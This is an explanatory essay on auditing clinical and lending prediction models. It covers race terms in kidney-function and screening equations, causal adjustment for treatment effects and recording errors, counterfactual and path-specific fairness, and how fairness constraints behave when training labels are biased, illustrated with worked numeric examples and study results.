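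Even measured filtration is an imperfect standard, because laboratories measure it in different ways. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the 2009 equation's estimates were right on average for Black participants and too low for others, but the gap between the two groups' errors stayed the same. That gap is therefore better established than the error in either group.

Results also vary between samples. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, covers 23 tests of equations on Black participants, of which five found overestimates and nine underestimates. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (Lamb, Barratt and colleagues, 2026), a study in England, found that leaving out the ethnic adjustment did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients, but it included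 only 60 of them. A multiplier estimated in one country may not be accurate for Black people in another.

### Who should bear the remaining error?

Inker and colleagues also varied the weight of Black participants from 0% to 100% in the data used to fit the new equation. This changed the error in each group but not the gap between the groups. As long as an equation uses only creatinine, age and sex, someone has to decide how to divide the error between the groups, and they do so by choosing the weights, as with the lung function norms.

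Inker and colleagues suggest that the refitted equation may be more equitable than dropping the multiplier, because it averages the difference across everyone instead of leaving all the error with Black patients. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that the refitted equation increases diagnosis among Black patients by reducing it among others, and would prefer a separate equation for each group. Williams cites a projection that 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and 5.51 million other adults would lose one. Inker and colleagues' projections imply a net gain of about 620,000 diagnoses among Black adults and a net loss of about 3.2 million among other adults.

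Whether a diagnosis helps depends on its accuracy. A lower estimate of kidney function can get a patient treated earlier, but it can also label a healthy person as ill and rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. A higher estimate can delay treatment and expose a patient to those drugs.

The choice of equation also affects when a patient can join the transplant waiting list. Under the guidelines that Williams describes, a patient can join before needing dialysis once the rate is 20 or less. For a 60-year-old Black man, an estimate of 20 under the 2009 equation becomes 18.6 under the 2021 one. If his estimate falls by 3 units a year, he can join about half a year earlier. For a man of the same age who isn't Black, 20 becomes 21.5, and he can join about half a year later.

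PracticeUpdate cites a study projecting that removing the multiplier would make 14,000 more Black patients eligible for a transplant and 60,000 more eligible for referral to a specialist. The 2021 equation would probably have a smaller effect, since it lowers Black patients' estimates only about half as far as dropping the multiplier does. Donor kidneys are scarce, so moving some patients up the list moves others down. Measuring filtration can show whether a particular patient has reached 20, but not which group should wait longer when the estimate is wrong.

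### Arguments for and against race terms

The physicians Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, the best-known critics of race correction, warned in 2020 that many race-adjusted algorithms may direct attention and resources away from minority patients and towards white ones, as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts. The warning fits the kidney multiplier, which raised Black patients' estimates of kidney function and so delayed their diagnosis and eligibility for transplants, although most of that adjustment matched a real difference in creatinine. It doesn't fit the cancer model, because fewer Black people would be flagged for screening if race were removed.

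Race can be useful for prediction even though it is a social category, which critics also cite as a reason to keep it out of formulas. The explanation that Zink and colleagues offer is entirely social: doctors ask some patients fewer questions, and some families know less about their relatives' illnesses. A critic named Jones makes a better argument in The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*: doctors who use race set a precedent for thinking that race is real. No calibration study could refute that concern, so removing a race term for this reason is a value-imposing adjustment. The concern would also apply to the cancer model, where acting on it would make predictions less accurate for both groups.

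In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) argue that doctors should use any variable that changes the probability of illness, including race. They show that patients of all races benefit when doctors use race alongside other information, because a doctor who knows more about a patient's risk can always make at least as good a choice for that patient.

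This argument holds if the predicted risks are correct and the doctor considers only the patient's welfare. The first condition can fail when the label is biased or when groups are too small, as with the separate models that Khor and colleagues fitted. The second fails for a transplant list, because an organ given to one patient is unavailable to others. But the argument is strong for diagnosing kidney disease from creatinine alone, where it supports using a smaller multiplier rather than none. *What is the general Welfare?* adds that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

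The extra accuracy from including race may bring little benefit. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race using survey data on about 18,000 US adults. The model without race was badly calibrated. Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1% had an actual risk of about 2%. Yet both models gave the same screening advice to 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black adults.

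Those who got different advice also had little at stake. Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening at $100 and the benefit of finding a case at 70 times that:

net gain from screening = $100 × (70 × risk − 1)

Screening is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1/70, or about 1.4%. A person with a true risk of 2% who isn't screened loses $40. Adding race was worth about $1.50 per person on average, and nearly $8 per person for Asian Americans. If the harm from using race exceeds this benefit, for instance because it makes patients trust doctors less, leaving it out could be better even though the predictions are worse.

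The result changes when screening is rationed. If a tight budget allowed screening only for people above a 6% risk, each person wrongly excluded near that cut-off would lose about $320. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) also finds that race may matter more when a model informs rationing.

A small error near the kidney disease threshold may matter little if the doctor repeats the test and considers other signs. The same error can add months to someone's wait for a transplant. The race terms in the cancer model would matter most if a clinic could screen only a fixed share of its patients, because they change who falls within that share.

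### Replacing race with measured causes

A third proposal is to measure whatever race stands in for. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends considering social and environmental factors instead of using race as a proxy for biology. Some defenders of race terms agree in principle. Manski and Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that doctors will need race only until they can better measure the factors linked to it, such as exposure to pollution.

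So far, the obvious substitutes for race have often been inadequate. Adding education, income and insurance did not remove the racial difference in the cancer study. Coots and colleagues added ten more variables to their diabetes model without race, including family history, waist size, income and food security, but it was still miscalibrated.

Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, tried three substitutes for race in 1,248 people with chronic kidney disease. Genetic ancestry worked about as well as race. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, Black participants' measured filtration was 12.8% higher than that of others. Accounting for body measurements and the amount of creatinine in urine, which partly reflect muscle, reduced this difference to 8.7%. Williams replies that the method Hsu and colleagues used to estimate muscle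 is inaccurate, and cites a French study in which muscle area on CT scans accounted for almost all of the difference in creatinine.

Using cystatin C instead of creatinine removed the need to include race. Cystatin C levels did not differ by race among people with the same age, sex and filtration, and estimates based on it were about as accurate for Black participants as creatinine estimates that included race. Nobody had to find out why creatinine differs by race, because whatever causes the difference doesn't affect cystatin C. For the cancer model, the equivalent would be a reliable family history for every patient, though that would probably leave much of the difference in risk unexplained.

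Better markers can be more expensive, and they still need checking. Lamb and colleagues estimated that a cystatin C test in England costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. Their cystatin C assay initially read too high, and only 72.5% of the estimates based on cystatin C alone were within 30% of measured filtration. Recalibrating the assay raised this to 89.5%. A hospital that adopts cystatin C to avoid using race should check its assay first, and it still needs to record race to check whether the new estimates are equally accurate across racial groups.

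## Checking causal adjustments: which influences are removed, and why

Replacing race with the causes it stands in for requires some idea of what causes what. Developers can draw that idea as a causal diagram, where an arrow from treatment to death means that treatment directly affects the chance of dying. They use these diagrams for two purposes, which are easy to confuse because the calculations look alike. One is to estimate a fact that past decisions have hidden, such as how many patients would have died without treatment. The other is to remove effects of race or sex that the developers judge unfair. A clinical trial could show that an estimate of untreated risk is wrong, but not whether an effect is unfair.

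### Risk that treatment has hidden

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 high-risk patients. Doctors treated 900, of whom 72 (8%) died, and left 100 untreated, of whom 20 (20%) died. Overall, 9.2% died, so a model trained on these records predicts a 9.2% risk for similar patients. A doctor who thinks that risk is low may decide not to treat the next such patient.

The doctor needs a counterfactual, the outcome if the patient were not treated. Nobody observed this outcome for the 900 treated patients. If doctors assigned treatment independently of patients' remaining risk, as if by coin toss, the 100 untreated patients resemble the rest, and the risk without treatment is 20%.

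Doctors rarely toss coins. If they treat sicker patients more often, severity affects both treatment and death. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder, because it distorts the comparison between treated and untreated patients. Suppose the records include severity:

| Severity | All patients | Untreated | Deaths among untreated | Death rate among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 600 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
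| Mild | 400 | 80 | 12 | 15% |

The analyst can now weight each rate by that group's share of all patients:

risk without treatment = 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%

This is right only if nothing else influenced both treatment and death. Some patients of each kind must also have gone untreated, and here the 40% depends on just 20 people. If nobody had recorded severity, the analyst could not have chosen between 20% and 30%. Without any assumption about the treated patients, the risk could be anywhere from 2% (if none of them would have died without treatment) to 92% (if all of them would have). If treatment killed nobody, the 72 who died despite it would have died anyway, so the risk is at least the recorded 9.2%.

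### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model mentioned earlier made this mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, which learned simple rules, found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

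A neural network was the most accurate model, but the team decided not to use it on patients. It had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and nobody could see what else it had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, to train a model whose terms people can read and edit one at a time. The model also learned that asthma lowers risk. They suggest deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Either edit would probably make the model worse at predicting the recorded deaths, so an auditor who tests the edited model on old records may wrongly reject the edit. Neither edit is based on a measurement of how much asthma raises an untreated patient's risk. Deleting the term assumes that asthma makes no difference, and redrawing it relies on the experts' judgement.

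Deleting the term may also remove too much. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach care earlier. Some of that advantage could remain if the hospital sent them home, but the benefit of intensive care would not. A diagram with separate paths for earlier arrival and intensive care would show which part of the term's influence the developer should remove.

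Caruana also points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep the asthma pattern, because its customers will still receive the usual care. Whether the edit restores accuracy therefore depends on the treatment condition the auditor recorded with the target.

### When the records are wrong as well

Hospitals rarely record deaths wrongly, but treatment can affect both other outcomes and how accurately staff record them. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the care-management data in which cost was used as a proxy for need. Among patients outside the programme, cost wrongly indicated high need in 37% of those without high need and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision led to more spending.

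Suppose the 1,000 patients' records concern heart attacks instead of deaths, and show them in 8% of treated and 16% of untreated patients. Staff watch treated patients closely and miss nothing, but they miss one attack in five among untreated patients, whose true rate is therefore 20%. If doctors assigned treatment independently of risk, the estimates are:

| What the developer corrects | Estimated risk without treatment |
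|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Recording errors only | 9.2% |
| Treatment only | 16% |
| Both | 20% |

Guerdan and colleagues correct both at once. They use the first section's formula for a recorded rate, with separate error rates for treated and untreated patients. To predict risk without treatment, the developer trains a model only on untreated patients and penalises its mistakes in a way that cancels the recording errors on average. The developer also gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble those doctors usually treated, so that the training data represent all patients.

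The method needs the same conditions as the severity calculation. It also assumes that error rates are the same for all patients with the same treatment and true outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge is unreasonable for the cost data. If the error rates are unknown, the developer can estimate them from two outside facts, such as the average true risk and the existence of some patients with no risk.

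The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they knew what would happen without treatment. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no predictions that were right, using 60,000 records.

| What the model corrects | Records miss 40% of events | 20% missed, 20% false alarms | 40% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2 | 54.9 | 46.8 |
| Recording errors only | 61.6 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
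| Treatment only | 51.4 | 75.1 | 61.9 |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 69.1 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| Both, with known error rates | 73.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

Correcting only for treatment worked best when misses and false alarms occurred at equal rates, because such errors don't move anyone's risk across the 50% line. They still distort the risk, so when both rates are 20%, a true risk of 10% appears in the records as 26%.

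Guerdan and colleagues also used data from two randomised trials, one of health insurance in Oregon and one of job retraining, and corrupted the outcomes at known rates. When they gave the method the correct error rates, it estimated the average treatment effect about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. The method did badly when they estimated the rates by assuming that some people were certain to have the outcome. In the Oregon data, the highest predicted risk without insurance was about 85%, so this assumption implies that the records miss about 15% of cases even when they miss none. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had the true outcomes.

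Confounders can be mismeasured too. Doctors may choose treatment by a patient's true severity while the records contain only a rough triage category, and adjusting for the category leaves some confounding in place. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Liu and Ghassami, 2026) proves that such data generally cannot determine the treatment effect, and calculates a range of possible effects instead. If the range includes zero, doctors still don't know whether the treatment helps.

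### Removing effects judged unfair

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use causal diagrams for a different purpose. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if a person would have received the same one as a member of a different group. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate the calculation with a tax authority's fraud model. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1:

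income = 0.5 + 0.2 (if born locally) + personal factor

Bob was born locally and has an income of 0.9, so his personal factor is 0.2. The analyst keeps that factor, recalculates Bob's income as if he were an immigrant, and gets 0.7. The fraud model is fair to Bob if it makes the same prediction for both versions of him.

Sometimes the fair prediction is also the most accurate. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges this group. Adding race to the insurer's model removes the overcharge, because the model can then account for the group's preference for red when estimating aggression. This is an accuracy-restoring correction, and accident records could confirm it.

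When group membership does affect the outcome, fairness of this kind usually reduces accuracy. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students from their race, sex, entrance-test scores and earlier grades. One of their fair models replaced each student's score and earlier grade with the difference between the actual value and the value predicted from race and sex. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all four inputs and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

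The subtraction removes every difference associated with race and sex, so it corrects an error only to the extent that the entrance-test scores and earlier grades understate what some students know. The larger prediction error doesn't show whether they understate it, because the researchers believe the first-year grades are biased too.

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) remove effects only along chosen paths through the causal diagram. In their example of a construction firm that gives applicants a strength test, they allow gender to affect hiring through the test, but not directly or through the number of children an applicant has. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue" because the same test would be hard to defend for accountants.

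Nabi and Shpitser also applied the method to COMPAS records. They allowed race to affect predicted reoffending through prior convictions but not directly, and found that the direct effect multiplied the odds by 1.3. Keeping that figure between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out lowered it to 64.0%. They treated convictions as a fair path only for illustration, and someone who thinks unequal policing affects convictions could reject that choice.

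### Dividing a 12-point gap

Suppose a lender's model predicts default, and the average prediction is 12 percentage points higher for group B than for group A. The model is additive:

predicted default = baseline + 3 (if in B) + 0.5 × neighbourhood deprivation + 2 × missing years of schooling

If group membership causes B's members to live in neighbourhoods that score 10 points higher on deprivation and to have two fewer years of schooling, the gap consists of 3 points directly from group membership, 5 through neighbourhood and 4 through education.

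| Paths removed | Gap left | A reason someone might give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | The lender should predict default as well as it can |
| Direct | 9 points | People with the same address and education should get the same prediction |
| Direct and neighbourhood | 4 points | Nobody should pay more because of past housing segregation |
| All three | 0 points | Group membership should have no effect at all |

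Evidence can show which removals improve accuracy, though lending data can't settle which row is right. If the 3 direct points arose because loan officers wrongly recorded some of B's late payments as defaults, removing them corrects an error. If people in deprived neighbourhoods default more often because jobs are scarce there, removing the other 5 points makes the predictions less accurate. A lender that removes both has made a mixed adjustment, and the recording errors justify removing only 3 of the 8 points.

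The size of the remaining gap also depends on how a developer removes a path. Subtracting 3 points from B's predictions leaves a gap of 9. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a linear model, forcing the direct effect to zero amounts to leaving the group out of the regression. But the refitted model gives neighbourhood and education more weight, because they partly stand in for group membership. If they explain 40% of the variation in membership, the gap is 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 10.2 points.

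Paths can also overlap. Suppose 2 of the 4 education points exist because deprived neighbourhoods have worse schools. Removing "direct and neighbourhood" effects then leaves 4 points if the developer keeps the neighbourhood's influence on schooling, and 2 points if not. In more complex models, the data may not determine such effects. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes one obstacle, called a recanting witness, where a variable would have to behave as if the person belonged to both groups at once. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) proposes effects that researchers can estimate in such cases, but they don't add up exactly to the total, so a split like 3 + 5 + 4 may not be possible.

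*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness leaves institutions to choose which causal paths are fair. Kusner and colleagues discuss admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women applied to more competitive courses than men and were rejected more often. They consider the path from gender through course choice to rejection fair if applicants chose their courses freely. A critic who thinks that schools steered girls towards certain subjects could accept the same causal diagram and data but call the path unfair.

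### Can race be a cause?

Some scholars, including Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who developed the argument, object that nobody can divide up the effects of race in this way. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasoning. A causal model has to let an analyst change one variable without automatically changing another. An object can't change from red to blue and stay crimson, because crimson is a kind of red. If certain neighbourhoods, names and schools are part of what it means to be Black in the US, changing someone's race while holding those things fixed makes no more sense.

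Kusner and colleagues reply that changing race is shorthand for a set of more specific changes. Some of these are easy to make, such as changing the name on a CV. When researchers randomly assigned names to CVs, those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Mossé and colleagues instead treat race as a summary of lower-level characteristics, just as red covers crimson and scarlet. Changing race then means changing some of those characteristics, and the analyst has to state which. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses a kind of counterfactual that doesn't require changing race in isolation.

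These replies are good arguments that race can cause worse treatment, but they don't settle the boundary between the lender's 3 direct points and the 5 that come through neighbourhood. If neighbourhood is part of race, that boundary depends on how the analyst defines race. Mossé and colleagues accept that their approach still needs normative judgements about what to compare. An auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about a specific change, such as a different name or address on the same application. The objection doesn't affect estimates of untreated risk, because doctors can withhold treatment.

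### Diagrams that data cannot confirm

Both uses of causal adjustment depend on a diagram that may be wrong. Even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams. Data can refute some of them, for instance by revealing a relationship that a diagram rules out. But Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not confirm the equations behind a counterfactual, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

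Valério and colleagues measured how much a fairness verdict depends on the causal diagram. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a group and two features, and trained a classifier on the features. An algorithm then produced diagrams that fitted the data and satisfied whatever assumptions the researchers imposed. The table shows how many negative predictions for the disadvantaged group would become positive if its members belonged to the other group.

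| Assumption | Predictions that switch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–60% |
| The features cannot affect group membership | 58% | 50–67% |
| Group membership does not directly affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0–7% |
| Group membership does not directly affect the second feature | 18% | 0–59% |

Forbidding one arrow in the causal diagram made an apparently unfair classifier look almost perfectly fair. The narrow interval in that row covers only diagrams without the arrow, so it isn't evidence that the arrow is absent.

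On COMPAS records, the algorithm still produced 352 causal diagrams after the researchers ruled out any causes of race, age and sex. On average across these diagrams, changing defendants' race from white to Black switched 27% to 42% of predictions from no reoffending to reoffending, depending on the type of model. The intervals were again narrow, but the method assumes no hidden common causes, which is doubtful for criminal records.

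The problem remains even without a causal diagram. A hospital that withholds treatment because recorded mortality is 9.2% has implicitly assumed that treatment makes no difference. Simple comparisons can also hide an effect. In an invented example from Nabi and Shpitser, a firm hires 6.0% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.2% of those without, so a conviction doesn't seem to hurt an applicant's chances. Yet among men, the firm hires 6% of those with a conviction and 20% of those without, and among women, 1% and 5%. The overall rates look similar because the firm prefers men, and convictions are far more common among men.

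When the data cannot determine the effect that matters, Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the hidden cause, removing a wider set of paths that includes the unfair one, or calculating bounds on the effect. They reject deleting arrows from the causal diagram until the calculation works, which they call "redefining success". *Causal Humility* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind a fairness claim may be less certain than the claim suggests, which is a reason to publish the results under several plausible diagrams.

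### Questions for the developer

An auditor should ask about the diagram, the removed paths and the estimand, which is the exact quantity that the analysis estimates.

- **Diagram:** Who drew it, and had they already seen the results? Which common causes did nobody measure? Does the conclusion survive if the analyst adds or removes the most doubtful arrow?
- **Estimand:** Does the output describe risk under usual care, risk without treatment, or risk in a world where group membership had no effect? Does that match the decision it informs? What study could show that the estimate is wrong?
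- **Removed paths:** Which complete paths did the developer remove, and how many points does each account for? Does each one carry a recording error or a real difference in the target? If the difference is real, who decided that the output should ignore it, and for what reason?

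## Checking fairness constraints and group-specific cut-offs

A developer can impose a fairness constraint without a causal diagram, often by giving each group its own cut-off. The constraint can correct for records that understate one group's qualifications, but if the records are right, it makes decisions less accurate and the developer needs a reason other than accuracy to impose it.

### Three kinds of equality

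Suppose a lender wants to accept qualified applicants, meaning those who would repay. Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, means that the lender accepts the same share of each group. Equal opportunity, or equal true-positive rates, means that it accepts the same share of each group's qualified applicants. Calibration within groups means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in every group.

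These requirements usually conflict when the groups differ. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of applicants with a high score and 20% of those with a low score are qualified, so the score is calibrated. Suppose also that the lender accepts everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with a high score | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 300 |
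| Qualified applicants accepted | 300 (75%) | 150 (50%) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

To raise B's true-positive rate to 75%, the lender would have to accept half of B's 750 low-scoring applicants. That would add 75 qualified people and 300 unqualified ones.

In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the groups have the same share of qualified people or the score predicts perfectly. Otherwise, if the score is calibrated, the groups' average scores will differ among qualified people, unqualified people or both. Here, qualified applicants average 50% in A and 40% in B.

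Alexandra Chouldechova separately proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. It follows from an identity that holds in any group:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × true-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the lender accepts, p is the share of the group that is qualified, and v is the share of accepted people who are qualified. In the example, v is 60% in both groups but p is 40% in A and 30% in B, so the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate can't both be equal across the groups.

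Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training, with no fairness constraint, produces calibration in many settings. They also show that the closer a score comes to the best possible one, the more it violates the other fairness criteria.

### Three hundred qualified people

Now suppose A and B each have 300 qualified people out of 1,000, but the records wrongly list 100 of B's qualified people as unqualified. The errors are random, so a model trained on these records can still rank B's 300 qualified people above the other 700. However, it gives each of the 300 only a 67% chance of being qualified, because the records list only 200 of them as qualified. A lender that requires a 70% chance would accept A's 300 qualified applicants and nobody from B.

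Accepting the best 30% of each group fixes this and selects exactly the right people. But if the records are correct and B has only 200 qualified people, the same rule accepts 100 unqualified people from B.

Equal true-positive rates can avoid that mistake. The table shows whom the lender accepts from B under each rule.

| The truth about B | No constraint, 70% cut-off | Best 30% of each group | Equal true-positive rates |
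|---|---|---|---|
| 300 are qualified, but the records miss 100 | Nobody | 300 qualified | 300 qualified |
| 200 are qualified, and the model can identify them | 200 qualified | 200 qualified, 100 unqualified | 200 qualified |
| 200 are qualified, scattered among 300 who look alike to the model | Nobody | 200 qualified, 100 unqualified | 200 qualified, 100 unqualified |

The lender accepts everyone in A whom the records list as qualified, so equal true-positive rates require it to do the same in B. If the model can identify B's 200 qualified people, the lender only has to accept them. If the model can't distinguish them from the others in a pool of 300, the lender has to accept all 300. It could also satisfy the constraint by rejecting everyone in both groups, but then it would lose A's 300 good customers.

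The top and bottom rows produce identical records, so no constraint can distinguish them. The lender needs outside evidence. For example, it could accept some of B's applicants as a trial and see whether they repay.

### Blum and Stangl's result

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl prove that equal true-positive rates can repair a wide range of errors. They assume that A's data are accurate and that B's are wrong in one of three ways:

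- Some of B's qualified people are missing from the data.
- The records list some of B's qualified people as unqualified.
- Both errors occur, and some of B's unqualified people may be missing too.

In each case the errors affect people at random. The proof also assumes that the best possible rules for groups A and B select the same share of people and are wrong equally often. It follows that both groups contain the same share of qualified people, although the rules that identify them can differ.

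Suppose the best rule would select 300 people from B, of whom 200 are qualified. If two-thirds of B's qualified people are missing from the data, about 67 of those 200 remain, along with the 100 unqualified people. A model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will now reject all of them.

A constraint of equal true-positive rates prevents this. Because qualified people go missing at random, the best rule still selects the same share of those who remain, so it still satisfies the constraint on the faulty data. A model that rejected everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A too, which would cause too many mistakes if A is large enough. When B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, the constraint recovers the best rule unless all of B's qualified people are missing or mislabelled.

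Other methods recover it less often. Equalised odds, which requires equal false-positive rates as well, works only when people are missing. Reweighting before training works for missing people or for wrong labels, but not when both occur, because the errors can cancel out in the totals. Suppose B has 300 qualified and 900 unqualified people, and the records mislabel 150 of the qualified and omit 600 of the unqualified. The records then show the correct share of qualified people in B, 25%, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people are labelled unqualified.

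Blum and Stangl also give an example in which equal selection rates fail. If B has 1,000 people, 500 of them qualified, and half of the qualified people are missing from the data, the best rule selects 250 of the remaining 750, or a third, compared with half of A. Raising B's rate to half would add 125 unqualified people. The best-30% rule avoided this problem because nobody was missing. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive exact conditions for recovery under equal true-positive rates and under equal selection rates.

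### Which constraints survive which errors

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) find that a rule that satisfies a fairness constraint on faulty data may or may not satisfy it on accurate data, depending on the error.

| Error in the training data | Equal selection rates | Equal true-positive rates | Equal false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records list some qualified members of B as unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
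| Records list some unqualified members of A as qualified | Holds | Usually fails | Holds |
| Test scores understate the ability of B's qualified members | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Test scores understate everyone in B | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If random errors label some of B's qualified people as unqualified, those still labeled qualified are representative of all the qualified people in B, so the measured true-positive rate stays accurate. But the measured false-positive rate becomes inaccurate, because the people labeled unqualified now include some who are qualified.

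A lender can satisfy a fairness constraint and still make worse decisions. Liao and Naghizadeh treated US data on repayment rates at each credit score as accurate, then lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a constraint, the simulated lender rejected all Black borrowers even at fairly low levels of error. All the constraints prevented this. But when the constraint required equal selection rates or equal true-positive rates, the lender's total return fell and the cut-offs rose for both groups, so errors in Black borrowers' records also led the lender to deny loans to members of the other group.

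This differs from Blum and Stangl's exact recovery because their model has no borderline applicants. Everyone the best rule selects has the same high chance of being qualified, and everyone else has the same low chance. Real credit scores vary gradually, so an error in the records moves the cut-off past some people. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a constraint has restored the right cut-off just because the errors fit Blum and Stangl's description.

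### Judging a constraint by faulty labels

Suppose the records miss 200 of B's 300 qualified people instead of 100. The table compares two rules that both accept the right people from A.

| Whom the lender accepts from B | Accuracy judged by the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95% | 85% |
| The best 300 | 90% | 100% |

Accepting the best 300 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, but appears to lower it by 5 when judged by the records. The true false-positive rate is zero in both groups. According to the records, it is zero in A but 22% in B, where the lender accepts 200 of the 900 people listed as unqualified, and this difference makes the decisions look unfair.

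Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found the same reversal in simulations. They created data in which the true labels were unrelated to group membership, changed some labels to disadvantage one group, and trained several models on the altered data. Fairer models were sometimes less accurate when scored against the altered labels, but they were more accurate than a model with no constraint when scored against the true labels. This advantage grew with the number of altered labels.

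The result depended on the groups being equal. Wick and colleagues also ran the simulation on COMPAS records, treating the original rearrest labels as the truth. When they kept the real difference in rearrest rates, enforcing equal selection rates reduced accuracy at first and improved it only after they had altered enough labels. A developer therefore can't attribute every measured loss of accuracy to errors in the labels.

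Wick and colleagues then made qualified members of the disadvantaged group scarcer in the training data. Two methods that equalised selection rates on those data overcompensated and disadvantaged the other group. A third avoided this by equalising the rates on a separate set of unlabelled people, which had no sampling error. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) offers developers software for such simulations and uses Blum and Stangl's result on people missing from the data as a case study.

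*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains the overcompensation mathematically and gives a test for the assumption that the groups are equal. In one of its invented datasets, the records list every man with a doctorate as qualified and no man with only a bachelor's degree. If label errors are random within each sex, the men's labels must be right, and 71% of men are qualified. The records list two-thirds of women with doctorates as qualified, so they miss at most a third of qualified women. Since they list 27% of all women as qualified, the true figure is at most 41%. Random label errors therefore can't explain the whole gap between men and women, and an auditor should reject a constraint that assumes they do.

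Passing the test doesn't prove that the groups are equal. Favier and colleagues show that many patterns of error can fit the same data, and that each implies different cut-offs.

### How often interventions improve both

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares ordinary training with several alternatives on face images with added label bias. At the lower level of bias, ordinary training had an accuracy of 84.8% and a gap in selection rates of 6.2 percentage points, both better than four existing alternatives. At the higher level, one alternative did slightly better than ordinary training on both measures, with an accuracy of 78.0% against 77.0% and a gap of 22.5 points against 25.2.

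*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested twelve fairness methods, singly and in combination, on seven types of model. On simulated data designed to contain the errors each method targets, single methods reduced the gap in equalised odds by an average of 1.8 points and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Combinations reduced the gap by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

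The results were much worse when the models used real records of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, to predict strokes within two years.

| | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the gap in equalised odds | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Runs that reduced the gap in selection rates | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the equalised-odds gap | 7.2 points wider | 16.3 points wider |
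| Average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

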